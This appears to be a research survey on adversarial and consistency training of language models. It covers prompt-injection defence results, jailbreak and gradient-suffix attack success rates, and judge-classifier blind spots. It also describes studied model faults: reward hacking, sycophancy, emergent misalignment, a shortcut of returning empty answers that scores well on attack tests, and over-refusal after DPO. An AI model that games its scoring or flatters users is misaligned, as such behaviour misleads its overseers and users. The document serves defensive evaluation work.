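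Repeated training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In Liu and colleagues' work, self-play alone lowered Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on a chat benchmark from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training on ordinary conversations raised it to 38.1%, but also raised attack success on the adversarial prompts from 27.2% to 37.2%. Diao and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety pairs with 7,000 to 14,000 general pairs per round, and general performance improved. A model trained on the general data alone did just as well on one of the two benchmarks, so the safety rounds don't explain that gain. Refreshing the reference can hide gradual damage, such as likelihood displacement, because each round measures change only from the previous one. The damage could build up without any single round looking unusual, so a developer should compare every version with the original model.

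Using the same reward model to judge both sides creates another blind spot. Liu et al. and Wen et al. both prove that the defender is safe against any prompt at the game's equilibrium, but only by the reward model's standard of safety. If the reward model misses a kind of harmful answer, training neither penalizes the defender for giving it nor rewards the attacker for eliciting it.

The clearest warning sign is an improvement that shrinks under another judge. Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard both for training and for most tests. According to Qwen3Guard, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 25.0% to 1.9%. In a separate test of what appear to be the same requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. This doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, because a model from Liu and colleagues' project,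 which used a different classifier for training, showed a similar gap (4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o). The two judges may have different standards, or both training classifiers may share a weakness.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training with Qwen3Guard and testing mostly with their original classifier, WildGuard. Eight of 11 measures were better than when they trained with WildGuard itself, which is evidence against overfitting to one judge. But both judges are safety classifiers and could make the same mistakes. People, or a different kind of judge, should also label a sample of responses from every round, including some that the training judge classified as safe.

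## Testing whether the model learned invariance or a cue

A second judge can catch harmful answers that the training classifier missed, but it can't show why a model resisted an attack. The model may have learned to ignore the disturbance, or to follow a rule that gives the same answers on the test set. A developer can tell these apart only by changing something that affects the rule but not the task.

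### A shortcut that attack tests missed

Meta-SecAlign (Chen et al.) found such a rule after training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with every injected instruction at the end of the data. The model resisted attacks but failed most of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. In one task, the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The system message already contained instructions, so the user's request was the last instruction in the input, and the model returned an empty response. A model trained with injections at varied positions explained its next step and called the file-reading tool. A model that returns nothing can't carry out an injected command, so it does very well on attack tests.

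The revised recipe puts the injection at the start of the data in 45% of the training prompts and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished answer followed by a new instruction, so it has to come at the end.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the model's own responses with answers from GPT-5 or from text-davinci-003, an older model. InjecAgent and SEP, in the table, are two other tests of injected instructions.

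| Source of both responses | Injection position | AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | AgentDojo attack success (%) | InjecAgent attack success (%) | SEP attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 59.8 | 14.7 | 53.8 | 99.7 |
| The model itself | End | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| The model itself | Varied | 84.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Varied | 15.5 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7 | 7.7 | 28.5 | 36.2 |

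The older model's answers also led to a score of 15.5%, even with varied positions. A collapse on ordinary tasks therefore indicates that training went wrong, but not which rule the model learned. GPT-5's answers preserved most of the model's usefulness but gave weaker protection. A plausible reason is that DPO made GPT-5's answer to the injected question less likely, while the trained model would have answered in different words. The choice of source can therefore matter even when both responses in a pair come from the same one.

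The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with Llama-3.3-70B, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call before training. With the same recipe, Qwen3.6-27B went from 89.7% to 87.6%. The fair measure of the shortcut's harm is therefore the fall from 59.8% to 15.5%, not the 69-point difference between the two trained models.

Two further tests suggest that the final recipe taught more than a rule about position. When Chen and colleagues hid several injections inside news articles, including in the middle, where none had appeared in training, the attack success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. They also asked the model to rewrite commands without obeying them, a test it would have failed if it had learned to skip anything resembling a command. The trained model rewrote them correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

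### Four methods of consistency training

Gupta and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what a model learns about misleading hints. They compared four kinds of consistency training, none of which uses preference pairs. Let $x$ be the plain question, $\tilde{x}$ the same question with a hint added, and $\pi_0$ the model before training.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples an answer to the plain question and trains the model to give it to the hinted question:

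$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's activations instead of its answers. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

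averaged over the tokens that the ends of the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues introduced this method after an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. When they copied the activations from a plain question into the model's run on the hinted one, it resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training on every token position was unstable, so they used only the shared ending.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how much each token draws on each earlier token in the two prompts. Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) samples many answers to both prompts. It then gives each answer to the hinted prompt the reward

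$$r = -(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(z - \hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the rates at which the model gives the hinted letter with and without the hint, and $z$ is 1 if this answer gives that letter and 0 otherwise. In the inflation example, the rates are 0.60 and 0.10, so an answer of C earns −0.20 and any other answer earns 0.30. When the rates are equal, the reward is zero for every answer.

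Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training hint suggested an answer and came before the question. Before each experiment, they recorded their predictions in an append-only file. Of the 27 outcomes they scored, 14 matched the predictions.

The table shows how often a false hint made the models give the hinted answer to questions they had answered correctly without it. The new hint types include an earlier answer planted in the conversation and a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

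| Training | Gemma, trained type (%) | Gemma, five new types (%) | Llama, trained type (%) | Llama, five new types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods worked on the trained type but helped less on new types. BCT left Llama's average unchanged, but it made the model less likely to repeat a planted answer (58.0%, down from 75.1%) and much more likely to accept a persuasive argument (74.3%, up from 50.9%).

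RMCT's results on Gemma are partly due to a bias towards answering D. After training, the model answered D to 54% of plain questions, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore shifted the original model's answers towards roughly the same mix of letters. Measured against this shifted model, RMCT was about as good as BCT on the new types. On Llama, it kept a clear lead.

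### True hints, moved hints and leftover errors

Gupta and colleagues then tested hints that named the right answer. They took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. Training greatly reduced both rates, by about the same amount. Depending on the method and model, the rate for right hints fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than the rate for wrong hints.

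Moving the hint had a much larger effect. When the hint came before the answer options, training usually removed most of its influence. When it came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT left Llama more easily misled than before training. RMCT on Llama held up best, but it was also less effective on later hints. Later hints are stronger even before training, so Gupta and colleagues also compared early and late hints that had misled the original model about equally often. In that comparison, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the early hints' influence and 17% of the late hints' influence.

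Training BCT with hints in all four positions also protected both models against hints at the end of the prompt, but it halved Llama's protection against hints at the start. True hints still lost at least as much influence as false ones.

In earlier work, the researchers had found that a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried a hint's influence to the answer. To see how the remaining errors arose, they took cases where a hint still misled a trained model and replaced these heads' activations with those from the same question without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model, while doing the same with random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. The small group of heads therefore still carried the hint's influence after training.

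This test examines only the questions on which training failed, most of which used new types of hint, so it doesn't show how training fixed the others. To find out, Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the hint-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the fixes, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken the hint before it reaches the heads. The evidence from attention is weaker. On Gemma, the heads that read the hint attended to it 11% to 14% less after ACT or AttCT, but the researchers had predicted a drop of at least 30%.

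### Is ignoring a true hint a fault?

All four objectives reach their optimum when the model ignores the hint. BCT trains the model to give the original model's answer to the plain question, whether the hint is true or false, so its loss is lowest when the hint has no effect. Of the 239 true hints in the training data, 144 disagreed with Gemma's answer to the plain question and 114 disagreed with Llama's, so on those questions BCT trained the models to reject a correct answer.

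Whether this is a fault depends on how much the hint reveals about the answer. Suppose a source names the right one of four options with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the named option by

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A source that guesses has $r = 0.25$ and a factor of 1, so ignoring it is exactly right. The training hints were true about 20% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.74. A model trained on these hints had no reason to trust them, even if it aimed only to answer correctly.

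A source that is right half of the time has a factor of 3, so ignoring its hints wastes information. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a particular wrong answer 5%, a hint naming the right answer should raise its probability to 56%, while a hint naming the wrong one should raise that answer's to 14%. The model's partial knowledge lets it benefit more from true hints without knowing which ones are true. Ignoring good hints loses the most accuracy on hard questions. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that correct hints raised accuracy on every dataset tested, with the largest gains where models had done worst without them.

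Losing the benefit of true hints is therefore what the developer asked for if the hints carry no information, as with random suggestions, but invariance was the wrong goal if they come from users who are often right. Neither case justifies the dependence on position, because a model that ignores a hint in one place and follows it in another is neither invariant nor using the hint as evidence.

Changing the target answers did not make the models better at telling true hints from false ones. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used the Bayesian calculation above, with $r = 0.8$, and another that used the answer key to correct or discard wrong targets. Both versions reduced the influence of true hints less than ordinary BCT did, but they gave less protection against false ones.

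### When the clean behaviour is the fault

Consistency training copies whatever the model does in its clean state. If a fault appears in 10% of clean responses and 60% of perturbed ones, perfect consistency lowers the perturbed rate to 10%. If the fault appears in 60% of clean responses and 40% of perturbed ones, the same training makes the model worse by raising the perturbed rate to 60%.

To test this risk, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow bad advice. Models with the spurious-correlation fault learned to rate restaurants partly by incidental words such as "ambiance". The sycophantic models were trained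 only on examples where the user's answer to a mathematics problem was right and the model confirmed it, and afterwards they confirmed wrong answers too.

The researchers then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again, in 602 runs altogether. The table shows the results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs behind each pair of figures. (The paper counts 80 runs for these two methods, although eight groups of 20 would make 160.)

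| Fault | ACT, runs that reduced it (%) | ACT, average change (points) | BCT, runs that reduced it (%) | BCT, average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100 | −55.2 | 95 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95 | −17.2 | 95 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 30 | +9.5 | 70 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10 | +18.8 | 35 | +10.0 |

ACT clearly made sycophancy worse. BCT also made it worse on average, but its result of 35% across 20 runs is within the range of chance. The results for spurious correlations are the most relevant to perturbed training data, because a model with that fault has learned to rely on a surface cue. Neither ACT nor BCT reliably removed the fault, and the other five methods reduced it in about half of their runs.

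These results seem to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used ACT and BCT to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models whose clean answers were usually sound, whereas their own models were often sycophantic in the clean state too. A comparison of Llama models supports this explanation. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned models.

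The methods also affected behaviour they were not training. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* shows that training against one disturbance can change a model's response to others. The table gives results for Gemma-3-27B, with sycophancy figures relative to the untrained model. The frustration score measures, from 0 to 10, how distressed the model's responses sound when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The last column shows how much harmful compliance increases when an attacker writes the first words of the response. MLPCT is a method related to ACT that compares activations inside the model's feed-forward layers.

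| Trained against | Method | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success (%) | Frustration score | Effect of supplied opening (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.00 | 49 | 4.50 | 52 |
| Sycophancy | MLPCT | 0.04 | 47 | 5.91 | 34 |
| Jailbreaks | BCT | 0.42 | 51 | 0.81 | 34 |
| Frustration | BCT | 0.94 | 87 | 0.54 | 40 |

Training the model to stay calm and keep helping a hostile user made it much easier to jailbreak. Jailbreak training reduced sycophancy and frustration but not jailbreaks, so those reductions can't have come from the model learning to resist jailbreaks.

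The best training target depended on where the disturbance appeared. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT compare activations or attention on text that the clean and perturbed prompts share. They did not help when the attacker wrote the start of the response, and they made frustration worse. Training with BCT against such openings eliminated their effect, and BCT also reduced frustration. None of the methods stopped a model from adopting a harmful persona when the biographical facts that prompted it came after the question.

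### Evidence from preference training

None of these studies trains on preference pairs sampled under the disturbance, so they test only methods related to same-state pairs. Training on same-state pairs labelled with an answer key has a different optimum, because the chosen response is right whether or not it agrees with the hint. Gupta and colleagues' finding about true hints therefore may not carry over if the pairs include true hints.

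Irpan and colleagues tested DPO using cross-state pairs. Training with DPO made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, very good at resisting false suggestions, but DPO was the worst method for this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against jailbreaks, it often matched or beat BCT, though the models then refused more harmless requests. The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it can't show how DPO changed the models' responses to correct ones.

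*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that DPO can learn a cue from the prompt. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which the text "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option. The chosen response was the right letter, and the rejected response was a random wrong letter. They then moved the text to a wrong option. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gave that option its highest score on 61.9% of questions, compared with 14.0% when the text was absent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the figures were 80.9% and 6.0%. These figures are based on next-token scores because the test cut the model's responses off before they reached an answer.

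Each response in these pairs was a single letter, so there was no style to learn from. The cue was the relation between the response and the prompt, and such a cue doesn't cancel within a pair. In the log-linear model described earlier, let a feature equal 1 when a response gives the hinted option. On the hinted inflation question, 60 of every 70 wrong answers are C, and the chosen D never matches the hint. The mean difference on this feature is therefore −0.86, almost as large as the difference of 1 on correctness. It is the same whether the D came from the clean or the perturbed state, so same-state sampling doesn't reduce this cue, although it does reduce cues in the writing.

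True hints can cancel this cue. If the hint correctly names D, every chosen response matches it and no rejected response does, so the difference is +1. The average over all pairs is zero when about 46% of them contain a true hint. The model answers D 95% of the time when the hint is true, so it gives few wrong answers to reject. With ten samples per question, the developer would need about twice as many questions with true hints as with false ones to reach that share.

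*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tested whether preference training can teach a model when to trust a source. The model first reached an answer from evidence, and a source then asserted the opposite. In the first experiment, the preference labels did not depend on the source's reliability. As pairs that favoured accepting the source were given more weight, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of sources no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. Before training, the model had accepted 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of chance-level ones, so training had removed some of its ability to tell them apart.

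In the second experiment, each source stated its probability $r$ of being right. The model should change its first answer exactly when $r$ is greater than its confidence $p$ in that answer. For example, a source with $r = 0.75$ should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%. DPO on examples covering many combinations of $r$ and $p$ raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while supervised training on the same chosen responses reached only 50%. This may help explain the failure of Gupta and colleagues' corrected targets, which also relied on supervised training.

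But the trained model still relied on a cue, the source's claim about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be reliable. The chosen responses were reports of the correct decision, so the experiment shows what preference labels can teach but not what same-state sampling adds.

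No study described here trains a model on same-state pairs and then tests it with hints that are true or have been moved. OI-Bench comes close because it tests on new tasks, but it reuses the training directives. RemoteShield tests an unseen disturbance, but its pairs mix both states.

### A test procedure

Different rules give different patterns of results. The table shows the probability of the right answer to the inflation question for six possible models. The weighing model treats the hint as coming from a source that is right half the time.

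| What the model does | No hint (%) | False hint before question (%) | True hint before question (%) | False hint after options (%) | No hint, options reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80 | 30 | 95 | 30 | 80 |
| Ignores all hints | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Avoids the hinted option | 80 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Ignores hints only before the question | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
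| Weighs hints as evidence | 80 | 67 | 92 | 67 | 80 |
| Always answers D | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A test with only false hints in the trained position can't distinguish the second, third and fourth models, and it ranks the fourth highest. The developer should also run every test on the original model. Another useful control is a model trained on the same responses without the disturbance. In Gupta and colleagues' study, this control produced about two thirds of BCT's improvement on Gemma with the trained type of hint, which means much of that improvement didn't come from seeing hints in training.

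The first test should use kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. New questions with familiar hints don't qualify, and neither do new tasks with familiar instructions. If the model improves greatly on the trained kind but little or not at all on the others, that suggests it recognizes the training examples. The developer should report results for each kind separately, because an average can hide a serious decline, as it did for BCT on Llama.

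In the second test, the developer moves the disturbance to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt and calculates the share of the original model's error that training removed at each position. A large reduction only at the trained position indicates that the model learned a position cue. The developer should also put legitimate instructions where the injections used to be. If the model ignores them, it has the fault that Chen and colleagues found on AgentDojo.

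The third test applies helpful versions of the disturbance to the same questions as the harmful ones. If a hint makes the option it names less likely than it was without the hint, the model has learned to avoid hinted answers. For an injected command, the helpful version is the same command from the user, which the model should follow. For a jailbreak, it is a harmless request in the same disguise, and a refusal suggests the model is reacting to the disguise.

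Accuracy on clean tasks should stay at its original level. A fall may mean that the model has become consistent by giving the same answer to everything. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend training for correctness alongside consistency to prevent this. At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma answer nearly every question with the same letter. Good accuracy on clean tasks doesn't rule out reliance on a cue. In Jia and Wu's main experiments, which used supervised training, models followed the misplaced reward text on 97% to 100% of questions but still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy without it.

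In the fifth test, the developer samples many answers to the clean and perturbed versions of each question and compares the two distributions. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) has a good design for this. It measures how often each final answer appears in complete responses, using 500 samples per condition for two of its three models. Its hints name answers that range from very unlikely to very likely when the model sees no hint. With 500 samples per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 3.2 percentage points.

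An agreement rate has to be compared with a baseline, which is 65.5% for the inflation question, as calculated earlier. Before training, a plain and a hinted answer agree only 30.5% of the time. A gap like this shows that the hint still affects the answer. Agreement above the baseline doesn't establish invariance either. If DPO pushes D to 100% on the hinted question, agreement rises to 80% even though the two distributions differ. Scoring complete answers is more reliable than scoring the first token, which can be misleading. For BCT on Llama, Gupta and colleagues first read the answer from that token, and the result disagreed with the written answer on 19.7% of prompts.

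The sixth test is an attack that adapts to the trained model. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model 0.5% of the time, but a gradient-based search for a misleading suffix succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% before training. The model had therefore learned something useful, but the gap between the two kinds of attack suggests that its protection depends partly on the form of the attack. An attacker trained against each defended model, as in the work on on-policy consistency training, complements this test well because it writes ordinary language.

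Inspecting the model's internals comes last, because it is better for explaining failures than for confirming success. If resetting the heads that carried the hint before training still corrects most of the remaining errors, the hint still affects answers through those heads, and a new kind of hint may too. Comparing activations on clean and perturbed prompts is a less reliable test. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the model became less sycophantic even though its activations on the two prompts moved further apart.
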